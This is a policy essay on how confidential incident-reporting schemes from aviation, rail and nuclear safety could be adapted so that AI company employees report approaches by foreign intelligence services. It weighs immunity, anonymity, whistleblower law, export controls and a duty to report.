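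The best evidence for giving unions and professional bodies a role in a scheme is that aviation groups opposed the FAA's programme in 1975 and recommended NASA's in 1976. NASA's arrival explains part of that change, but the groups also gained a lasting role through the ASRS advisory committee, whose security group checked whether NASA was keeping reports confidential. Finlayson and Newton were told that the committee's political influence had protected the system's budget in difficult years. Yet four pilot programmes lapsed even with unions on their committees, and in the best-documented case the union let the agreement expire. A union that can end a scheme has more influence over the employer, so its recommendation carries more weight with members, but the scheme can then be used in bargaining.

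Seeing reports put to use seems to do more to keep people reporting than to get them to start. Nuclear operators told Finlayson and Newton that, apart from penalties, their main concern was whether anyone would use the reports. In 1982 the ASRS advisory committee examined a sample of 353 reports and judged 97.7% of them relevant to safety. Most readers who answered its questionnaire said that ASRS publications had alerted them to hazards they hadn't known about. But the committee advocated for the system, and people who disliked the publications may not have replied. The VA's NASA system also had a newsletter but still shut down.

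The ASRS had no record of keeping its promises when its first 1,464 reports arrived, so such a record cannot explain how it began. The VA's system started with NASA's 26 years without a known breach, but few nurses used it. Breaking a promise, however, can do lasting damage. In 1975, pilots still resented the FAA for withdrawing immunity from the near-collision study.

Two conditions together fit most of the cases, though no single feature separates the successes from the failures. People report when the party they fear has made a promise that covers what they fear, and someone they already trust tells them to believe it. Pilots had both in 1976. In 1975 they had the FAA's promise, but their own organisations told them to distrust it. VA nurses also had a promise, but it added little to existing hospital policy. Fitting an explanation to the cases after the fact proves little, so a scheme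 from another industry is a fairer check.

### The railroads

C3RS combines parts of NASA's system and the airlines' programmes. Suppose a conductor sets a switch for the wrong track and notices just before a train reaches it. He reports this to NASA, which removes his name and passes the account to a peer review team of union members, managers and an inspector from the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The team looks for causes and proposes a remedy. The railroad carries it out and tracks its effect, and employees then hear what changed. The railroad never officially learns who made the mistake, but unlike NASA, it can fix the switch.

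The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) pays for the system, which began as a pilot in 2007 and became permanent in 2014. Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak took part in the pilot, and each was studied for five years, according to the FRA's *C3RS is Implementing Corrective Actions and Expanding Within the Railroad Industry* (2016). The agency reported fewer derailments at one site halfway through, in *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012), and better safety at a second, in *Another C3RS Site Improves Safety at Midterm* (2013). These results are encouraging, but they come from the agency that was paying for the scheme, and derailments at a single site can fall for other reasons.

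Participation grew slowly. By August 2022, fifteen years after the pilot started, 23 of the nearly 800 American railroads had joined, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). Participating railroads told GAO they had gained more safety information and a better safety culture, although according to Lassen's *GAO report finds FRA's close-call program is underused* (2022), they also found notable flaws. GAO recommended that the FRA share what it learned with the whole industry, partly to show other railroads the benefits.

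The low figure reflects how many employers agreed to take part, and is little evidence of whether workers trusted the system. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's consent because the FAA's promise covers every pilot, whereas a conductor is protected only if the railroad has signed an agreement. That requirement may be unavoidable if the promise is to bind the employer, which the ASRS has never offered.

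In March 2023 all the largest freight railroads, known as Class I, committed to joining C3RS. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers the first nine months of one railroad's trial, which was for engineers and conductors at three terminals. Each terminal had its own review team, and the two unions held four of its seven seats. The railroad had promised not to discipline employees who made reports, and union representatives were helping to run the scheme, so both conditions for trust seemed to be in place.

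Team members said that many employees still doubted both the confidentiality and the protection from discipline, and that reports often lacked the detail needed to analyse an incident. The trial was due to last only twelve months, and the railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, so employees had reason to wonder what would happen to these protections when the trial ended. Many crews had also heard little about the trial. Its launch took place over two days where crews report for work, so anyone off duty missed it. The evaluators, from the Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, spoke to team members, safety managers and inspectors, so their account of what ordinary crews thought is second-hand.

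The trial suggests that giving a union a formal seat does not have the same effect as a recommendation from a trusted colleague. One team recognised this and sought out experienced, respected employees to persuade first. The evaluators concluded that trust grows as employees see colleagues report without being disciplined and see improvements follow. The ASRS had no such record in 1976 and still received hundreds of reports a month, but pilots' organisations across the country were recommending it and the FAA had offered to waive penalties that it regularly imposed.

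The three teams also failed to share lessons beyond their own sites, a mistake that had helped cause the crash of TWA flight 514. One team replaced outdated terminology at its own terminal. When the researchers asked, it agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed the change anywhere else. Local teams understand a vague report better than a distant analyst would, but somebody still has to read all the reports together.

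### Plans for nuclear plants and airport security

The NRC began to consider a reporting system modeled on the ASRS after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident drew attention to human error. Finlayson and Newton's completed plan had a third party to receive reports, a waiver for inadvertent and noncriminal violations, and an advisory committee. They interviewed 18 NRC staff and 11 people from four utilities, and ran a trial with invented incidents in which eight employees of an engineering firm acted as reporters and analysts.

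The interviews showed why reporters are harder to protect in a small industry than in aviation. The country had fewer than 90 plants, most of them unlike the others. Managers shown a sample report said that, even after heavy editing, they could tell whether an incident had happened at their own plant and make a good guess at who was involved. Finlayson and Newton therefore proposed to publish alerts about single events only rarely, and otherwise to combine at least three months of reports into studies of trends. That would have protected reporters but denied operators the quick, visible results they said they wanted.

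They expected 5,000 to 7,000 reports a year. The upper figure is what the ASRS received from all of American aviation in 1984, so it was probably far too high, especially since the VA system later received fewer than 200 a year.

Finlayson and Newton urged the NRC in 1986 to start the full system as soon as possible, but the NRC does not appear to have done so. Connell later wrote in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the nuclear industry had "adopted a similar approach" to complement its traditional methods. She did not say who received the reports or whether the 1986 plan had played any part.

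Connell also described a NASA proposal closer to the subject of foreign approaches, a separate system for reports about aviation security. The ASRS had received more and more of these reports after the attacks of September 2001. A study found them so sensitive that they needed different methods of analysis, and many people who worked in security had never heard of confidential reporting. The separate system would probably have had stronger protections and its own group of advisers from industry and government.

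### Why the schemes exclude deliberate acts and crimes

Every safety scheme in the table whose rules are known withholds some protection in cases of crime or of deliberate or reckless acts, although each sets different limits. The nuclear plan would have done the same. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* says that a voluntary system "usually must exclude" criminal and intentionally unsafe acts, but it does not explain why.

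One reason to keep the penalty for deliberate violations is deterrence. If filing a report cancelled it, a pilot could plan a violation for even a small gain and write to NASA that evening to avoid punishment. A penalty can't deter a pilot from misreading an altimeter in the same way, because the pilot gains nothing by it and doesn't choose to do it.

A scheme also needs the consent of people outside it, such as passengers and patients' families. They may accept that a nurse keeps her job after misreading a label, but few would accept it if she had knowingly injected the wrong drug. Reynard thought that even the broad waiver for honest mistakes could not have lasted.

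The third reason is that people may use a scheme as a refuge. Utility managers told Finlayson and Newton they feared that workers would file trivial reports to avoid losing construction jobs or to influence a labour dispute. ASRS staff had received some improperly motivated reports, but knew of nobody who had sent them repeatedly. Their analysts noted any doubts about a reporter's truthfulness, and told reporters that NASA would publish an allegation only if it mattered to safety across the industry. Using a scheme this way would also cause the resentment among colleagues that Reason warned of.

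These reasons justify having exclusions, but the exclusions deter more people than they are meant to, because a person has to report before someone else decides whether the act was a slip or a choice. A nurse who skipped a label check may expect her manager to call this at-risk behaviour, but if she sees a one in ten chance that he will call it reckless and she will lose her job, she may well keep quiet about something the hospital would have forgiven.

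Nobody seems to have counted these lost reports, and they would be hard to count. There is indirect evidence that the line matters. The pilots' union at American Airlines let a programme lapse partly because it would not accept any process that labelled its members reckless. Marx's airline figures on knowing violations, if roughly right, suggest that the doubtful cases are not a small group.

Someone unsure whether a scheme excludes their report risks much less if they can only lose the protection than if the report itself may be used to convict them. An ASAP report can be used against its author in Big Five cases. NASA does pass on reports of crimes, but it seems to receive few of them. In the early 1980s its programme manager, a lawyer and qualified pilot, screened incoming reports himself, and Finlayson and Ims wrote that reports of crimes or accidents were rare.

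Germany's espionage law protects conduct that these schemes exclude, probably because of timing. A pilot's deliberate violation is usually over when he reports it, so forgiving him yields only information. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service may still be passing on secrets, and the state can stop this sooner by offering exemption from punishment to those who report themselves. The exemption is also hard to abuse, because people cannot keep spying once they have reported themselves.

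## Which parts of the design would work for AI staff

A scheme for reporting foreign approaches could not turn away reports of crimes and deliberate violations, as a safety scheme can, without losing much of the information it needs. The approach may itself be a crime, and the people with the most to report have often acted deliberately. Other parts of the aviation design fit AI staff better, though most would need changes.

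### Inadvertent mistakes and deliberate answers

Like Captain Ferguson, an engineer who answered a fake consultancy's questions for a fee would probably fail the FAA's test of an inadvertent violation, because she chose to take the call. She could argue that she was mistaken about who was asking, much as Richard Boeta was mistaken about his jet's authorisation. That mistake might excuse her for helping a foreign state, but not for breaking her employer's ban on outside work, which she knew about.

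It would be better to ask how soon she reported. The FAA gives pilots ten days to report from when they became aware of a violation, or should have become aware of it. The engineer's ten days could run from when she first suspected who the client was, and her messages would give some evidence of when that happened. The "should have" standard would have to be dropped, because an investigator rereading the exchange will find an early warning sign in almost any such case, such as a sender who would not name a topic, and could then argue that her deadline passed months ago.

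The promise would also need limits. A report is much less useful to the company if the engineer comes forward only after the FBI has called. Someone who sold files knowing who was buying them might escape punishment in Germany after reporting it, but no American company can grant immunity from prosecution for espionage. A company could reasonably exclude that person from the promise, though it would lose a few of the reports it would most like to have.

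### Reports that describe a crime

NASA sends reports of crimes to prosecutors with the reporter's name attached. For AI staff, this rule would remove confidentiality from almost every useful report, including those from engineers who refused a recruiter as well as those who took a fee. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes both attempted and completed theft of trade secrets for a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison. A recruiter may therefore commit a crime just by asking for an unreleased training method, and the receiver of the report would have to give prosecutors the name of an engineer who refused and reported the request the same day.

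The receiver should tell investigators what the recruiter did but withhold the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to share it. American law seems to allow this. Concealing a felony is a federal crime, but courts have generally required an active step, such as lying to investigators, and not just silence. A grand jury could still subpoena the receiver's records. NASA limits that risk by keeping almost no records that identify reporters, but here investigators may need the reporter's help for months, as the FBI needed the GE engineer who kept writing to Xu Yanjun. The receiver could give each reporter a code and keep no names. Reporters could then use their codes to add information or answer questions left for them, and a court could not make the receiver disclose a name it did not have.

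### Removing names in a team of forty

Suppose that an AI company with 4,000 employees has a team of 40, three of whom come from the same country. One of the three reports that officials there have visited her parents. The receiver wants to warn other companies, and each detail it adds to the warning leaves fewer people whom it could describe:

| What the warning mentions | People it could describe |
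|---|---|
| The company | 4,000 |
| The team | 40 |
| The country | 3 |
| That the reporter went home last summer | Perhaps 1 |

NASA's analysts can remove the date and airport from a report of a misread instruction and still tell other pilots what they need to know. When a foreign state pressures an AI researcher's family, the country is among the most useful facts in the report. Without it, security teams would learn only that a state has pressured a researcher's family, which they already assume happens.

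Hiding a reporter's identity from the foreign state is even harder, because the state knows whom it has visited. If its officials visited four researchers' families that year, they could narrow the source of a warning about such visits to those four researchers, even if the warning named no company, team or country. Combining several months of reports into one study, as Finlayson and Newton planned for nuclear plants, would make the reporter harder to identify but delay the warning.

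If a fake consultancy has written to 500 people, a warning that gives its name and telephone number reveals almost nothing about who reported it. The body receiving reports could publish those details within days and hold back anything about relatives until it had enough cases to combine.

### Fifty reports a year

No counts have been published, so any figure for AI staff is a guess. If ten firms each received five reports a year, the total would be fifty. At its February 2026 pace, NASA's aviation reporting system receives that many in under four hours. Even the system NASA ran for the VA, which the Inspector General suggested closing, received more than fifty a year.

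With so few reports, nobody could study trends the way ASRS analysts do. Collecting them in one place would still help, because a single company may be unable to detect a campaign. Suppose a fake consultancy writes to two people at each of the ten firms, and each person independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. A given firm has a 4% chance of hearing from both of its people, and the chance that at least one of the ten firms does is about 34%. An office that takes reports from all ten has a 93% chance of receiving at least two. A company can dismiss one report as an odd recruiter, but two from different firms about the same consultancy deserve an investigation.

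A small office would also cost a lot per report, probably more than the VA paid. It might still be worth the money if one report revealed a working channel into a company, but the sponsors would have to accept years in which no report did.

### Who can waive which penalty

A pilot who reports to NASA mainly fears punishment by the FAA, and the FAA itself promised leniency. An AI employee may fear five parties, none of which can promise leniency on behalf of the others.

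| Who could harm the reporter | What they could promise | Where the promise stops |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | No dismissal or discipline, and continued pay and share vesting | It binds no public authority |
| Justice Department | No prosecution, or no use of the report as evidence | California prosecutors could still use the state's own trade-secret law |
| Immigration authorities | No refusal of a visa or residence because of a report | Different departments decide on visas and on status inside the country |
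| Commerce Department | Not to count a report against an export licence | It would be ignoring evidence about risk |
| Foreign state | Nothing that the reporter could rely on | |

The Justice Department has made similar promises in other fields. In April 2024 its Criminal Division launched a pilot programme offering non-prosecution agreements to individuals who disclosed certain corporate crimes, such as foreign bribery, including crimes they had taken part in. The programme did not cover espionage, but it shows that prosecutors can publish their terms in advance.

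The promises also depend on one another. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A promise from the immigration authorities therefore gives her little protection if her employer can still dismiss her.

Some employees may distrust the government for reasons unrelated to spying. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic told investors officials might respond to its public positions with visa decisions affecting its staff. An employee who believes this would probably not give the same government a record of her family's dealings with foreign officials.

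### Losing access without being punished

An AI researcher can do little research without access to the newest models. If her company withdraws that access on the day she reports an approach, her career suffers much as it would from a suspension, even if the company calls this a precaution. The company may still be right to withdraw access, for the same reason that governments keep their discretion over security clearances.

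Export law adds to the risk for a researcher who reports an approach. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI companies manage this as defence firms do, with written plans for who may see what and deeper vetting for more sensitive jobs. For the middle tier of vetting, it borrows the arms-export rules' test for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, which include continuing contact with their agents. As the article mainly argues, this is better than judging people by nationality. But a researcher who has reported three visits by officials to her parents has supplied evidence of such a contact, while a colleague who kept quiet about the same visits has nothing on file. Vetting would have to treat contacts that employees volunteer more leniently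 than contacts they hide, as the rules for security clearances partly do.

A researcher who reports an approach might never learn what the vetting concluded. California law requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of an employee to disclose it, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. But Just Security quotes a witness who told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a candidate. It suggests that the federal government could do the sensitive part of the vetting and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but the researcher could lose her access because of her own report without being able to challenge the decision.

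Stricter technical controls could make it safer to let a frightened researcher carry on working. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states. It requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two to be present in the most secure areas. If nobody can copy a model alone, the company takes a smaller risk by keeping her in her job.

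A company that restricts an employee's access after she reports an approach by a foreign state could still promise her full pay, continued vesting, a date on which the restriction ends unless someone renews it, and a decision by people outside her team. It could also publish how many reporters lost access each year and for how long. If it received only five reports a year, it might have to publish these figures every few years instead to avoid identifying anyone.

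### False reports

Most pilots write to NASA about their own mistakes, and a pilot has little reason to invent one. A report of a foreign approach, however, can accuse someone else. An employee could claim that a rival had met a foreign official, and colleagues of Chinese origin would be the easiest targets. Reviewers could not check most of the claim, because the meeting supposedly took place in private.

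A foreign service could also abuse the scheme. It might have a person it had already recruited report a harmless approach to gain the security team's trust. Or it might have people report invented approaches to see which ones the receiver warned companies about.

The simplest protection against false accusations is to accept only reports of approaches made to the reporter, and to send accusations against colleagues to the company's ordinary investigation process, where the accused can answer them. The receiver should also ask for the messages, phone numbers or payment details that most genuine approaches leave. But a threat relayed by a researcher's mother over the phone leaves no such trace, so the receiver would have to accept some reports on trust.

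### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that it considered minor. It could not screen its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

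The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the US restriction on these models the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals and that other companies could face the same restriction. According to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested a general bar on foreign employees' access to frontier models, but industry objections kept it out of an executive order that month.

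Nobody seems to have measured how the order affected employees' willingness to report approaches, so its effect can only be inferred. Foreign staff learned that they could lose access to their own company's models in an afternoon because of their citizenship. Someone who already expects to be suspected because of their citizenship has good reason not to file a report that seems to confirm the suspicion. De-identification would not help, because it protects individuals but not groups. If a receiver announced that 30 of its 50 reports came from citizens of one country, an official who wanted to exclude those citizens could quote the figure.

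A calmer employee might reason that keeping quiet had not protected people, since the order had nothing to do with anyone's conduct and those who had never reported a foreign contact lost access along with everyone else. The order also lasted only 18 days. I expect fear to outweigh this reasoning for most people, especially while the government remains free to do the same again.

The order would also have been a poor defence against spies among the staff. American export rules do not normally count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, although Anthropic's statement uses the broader term "foreign national". The Saudi engineer whom the FBI arrested at OpenAI in October was a permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so a restriction that followed the usual definition would not have affected his access.

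### Company policies, security standards and whistleblower laws in late 2026

AI companies teach their staff to recognise approaches by spies. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Mint, reports that OpenAI trains employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. The training also covers agents who use romance to get close to a target. The article doesn't mention any promise OpenAI makes to employees who report an approach, though a company could publish such a promise without telling spies anything useful.

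At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, the people who would receive the report may come from law enforcement or intelligence. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin. People with this background can recognize a real approach and know whom to call, but an employee with something to confess may feel that telling them is like going to the police.

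The draft standards mostly cover vetting and control. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each level and restrictions that continue after people leave the company. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the document, though according to the acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement. The summary of its personnel measures lists no protection for employees who come forward. The document leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without the government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI companies hire security officers like those at defence contractors and examine employees' finances, foreign contacts and social media behaviour.

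According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting among the forms of assistance. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that in October a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force set up a committee on "reporting and response mechanisms", but does not say who would report what to whom.

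Whistleblower laws cover some of these reports, although legislators wrote them mainly for employees who expose their employers. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee who tells the authorities, or someone at work with the power to investigate, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It does not require the violator to be the employer. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian* (2015), a California appeals court upheld a verdict for a dental worker whose employer had dismissed her after she told the police that a colleague had stolen her ring. An engineer who reports a stranger's attempt to buy trade secrets has a good argument for the same protection. A researcher who reports that foreign officials visited their parents abroad has a weaker argument, because the officials may not have broken any American law.

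The section also does not settle what happens to her access. An employer can defend itself by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A court would have to decide whether a security risk counts as an independent reason when the company learned of it only from the report.

Laws written for AI staff fit less well. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, mainly when they disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act by their company, and a foreign recruiter's message is neither. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, comes closer because it would protect employees who report security lapses that could let someone, including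 a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology. An employee who reported that she had complied with a recruiter's request might be describing such a lapse, but the bill would protect her only from her employer, not from prosecution.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would help almost any AI employee approached by a foreign state. It gives people immunity from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. An engineer can therefore tell a lawyer exactly what a recruiter asked about, whatever her confidentiality agreement says. The immunity does not cover what she has already told the recruiter.

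Proposals for confidential AI reporting have focused on dangerous models. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. That organisation would resemble a third-party receiver, but the group was concerned with risks that companies were hiding, and a company has no wish to hide a foreign state's approach to its staff. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where companies could share information about threats to AI security. A shared receiver for reports of approaches might be based there, although the Department of Homeland Security, which would lead the centre, is also an immigration authority.

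### One researcher and four schemes

Imagine a researcher called Mira, who develops training methods at an AI company in San Francisco and holds a work visa. In May two officials visit her parents abroad, ask what she does and mention her father's pension. In June they return and leave a number for her to message. Mira sends two paragraphs about her team's work, hoping the officials will leave her parents alone. She believes everything she sent is public, but a week later she realises that one sentence describes an unreleased method, and she wants to tell someone.

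Under a just-culture policy, Mira would tell her company what happened, and the company could promise not to discipline her for an honest mistake. Managers applying the substitution test would ask whether a colleague with parents in the same position might have done the same, and many would say yes. The policy handles blame well but doesn't address the officials, who will probably come back in July, and the company has to decide what Mira may work on until then. Before interviewing her, the company's lawyers should tell her that they represent the company, not her. The company could also pass her account to the FBI without her consent.

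An outside confidential adviser could help Mira before she told anyone else. The adviser would have to be a lawyer, because courts give little protection to conversations with other kinds of counsellor. Mira could tell the lawyer everything, including the sentence about the unreleased method, and the lawyer could ask the company or the FBI what they would offer an unnamed client in her position. The lawyer could not waive any penalty, and attorney-client privilege would not cover advice on how to go on supplying the officials. If the same visitors had approached the parents of two other researchers, each researcher might have a different lawyer, and nobody would notice the pattern. Someone other than Mira's employer also needs to fund the adviser, or staff will doubt that the adviser is on their side.

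A receiver shared by several firms could notice the pattern. Each firm would sign an agreement not to seek reporters' names or use the reports for discipline. Mira would get a code, and some months later the receiver would tell member firms that officials of a certain state had begun visiting researchers' parents. But Mira's own company would not know that the officials had a channel to her or that one of its methods had leaked, so it could not fix either problem. The agreement also would not bind the Justice Department or the immigration authorities. A further reason for the receiver to keep codes instead of names is that it would become a target, since any intelligence service would value a list of researchers whose families are open to pressure.

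A statute could give Mira the strongest protection. Congress could forbid prosecutors to use her report or anything derived from it, bar her employer from dismissing her, stop the immigration authorities from refusing her residence because of the report, and keep it out of civil lawsuits. Congress has already given some patient-safety reports a similar protection in court. But legislators would probably exclude people who knowingly sent information to a foreign government, and Mira knew whom she was writing to. The ordinary American defence of duress would probably not protect her, since it generally requires a threat of imminent death or serious injury, and the officials only mentioned a pension. She would need something like the German exemption for people whom a foreign power has pressed into helping. Even then, the government could restrict her access, and no statute could protect her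 parents.

Mira would do best to see the legal adviser first and let the adviser approach her company. The adviser scheme is also the easiest to set up, because it needs no agreement between competitors and no act of Congress. It would help her more if the company had already published what it would do about pay and access in cases like hers, since the adviser could then tell her what to expect. The shared receiver would add most for people who had only received a message, whose reports are easy to make and safe to pool.

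### The case for compulsory reporting

All four schemes leave the decision to Mira, which many security officials would consider a mistake. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A company facing such an adversary may learn of an approach too late if it hears only when an employee feels safe. According to Mint, Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that a spy can do damage without stealing a model, because it is also useful to know what a company is working on and who its partners are. Mira's two paragraphs contain that kind of information.

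Vetting cannot replace reporting here. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that checking people's identity and then trusting them misses threats that develop later. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but his point applies to Mira, who would have passed any check before May.

A duty to report would also help some employees. As with cleared staff, reporting would not single anyone out. An engineer could tell a persistent recruiter that her contract obliges her to pass on his messages, which may make him stop. A duty also limits favouritism. The US Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* bars security managers from holding back reports because of who made them. This prevents a manager from protecting a friend, but also from protecting Mira.

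The government's existing rules would not cover most AI staff. Under Department of Defense guidance, even uncleared people in sensitive positions fall outside the contractor programme and should ask their government customer what to report. An AI company could, however, write a reporting duty into its employment contracts.

The duty to report foreign contacts would have to be narrow. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. If half the staff of a 5,000-person company each had ten close friends or relatives abroad, a rule like the one for cleared staff would mean recording 25,000 relationships, nearly all of them innocent. Most of the work would fall on foreign-born employees. Australia's test, which covers contacts that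 are suspicious, unusual or persistent, would be a better model, but it should also cover any request for internal information and any pressure on relatives.

Even a narrow duty to report would do little to make Mira come forward, because only she, her parents and the officials know about the visits. By the same rough calculation as for cleared staff, if the chance of discovery is 5%, a penalty for silence would change her mind only if discovery were at least 20 times as bad for her as reporting. A company can make reporting less harmful much more easily than it can make a secret visit easier to discover.

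A duty to report can be combined with a promise of protection, as it was in the VA's hospitals. An AI company could require its staff to report any approach and guarantee that nobody who did so within ten days would lose pay, vesting or their job because of it. The duty would bring in reports from people who have done nothing wrong, and the guarantee would give someone like Mira a reason to make a harder one.
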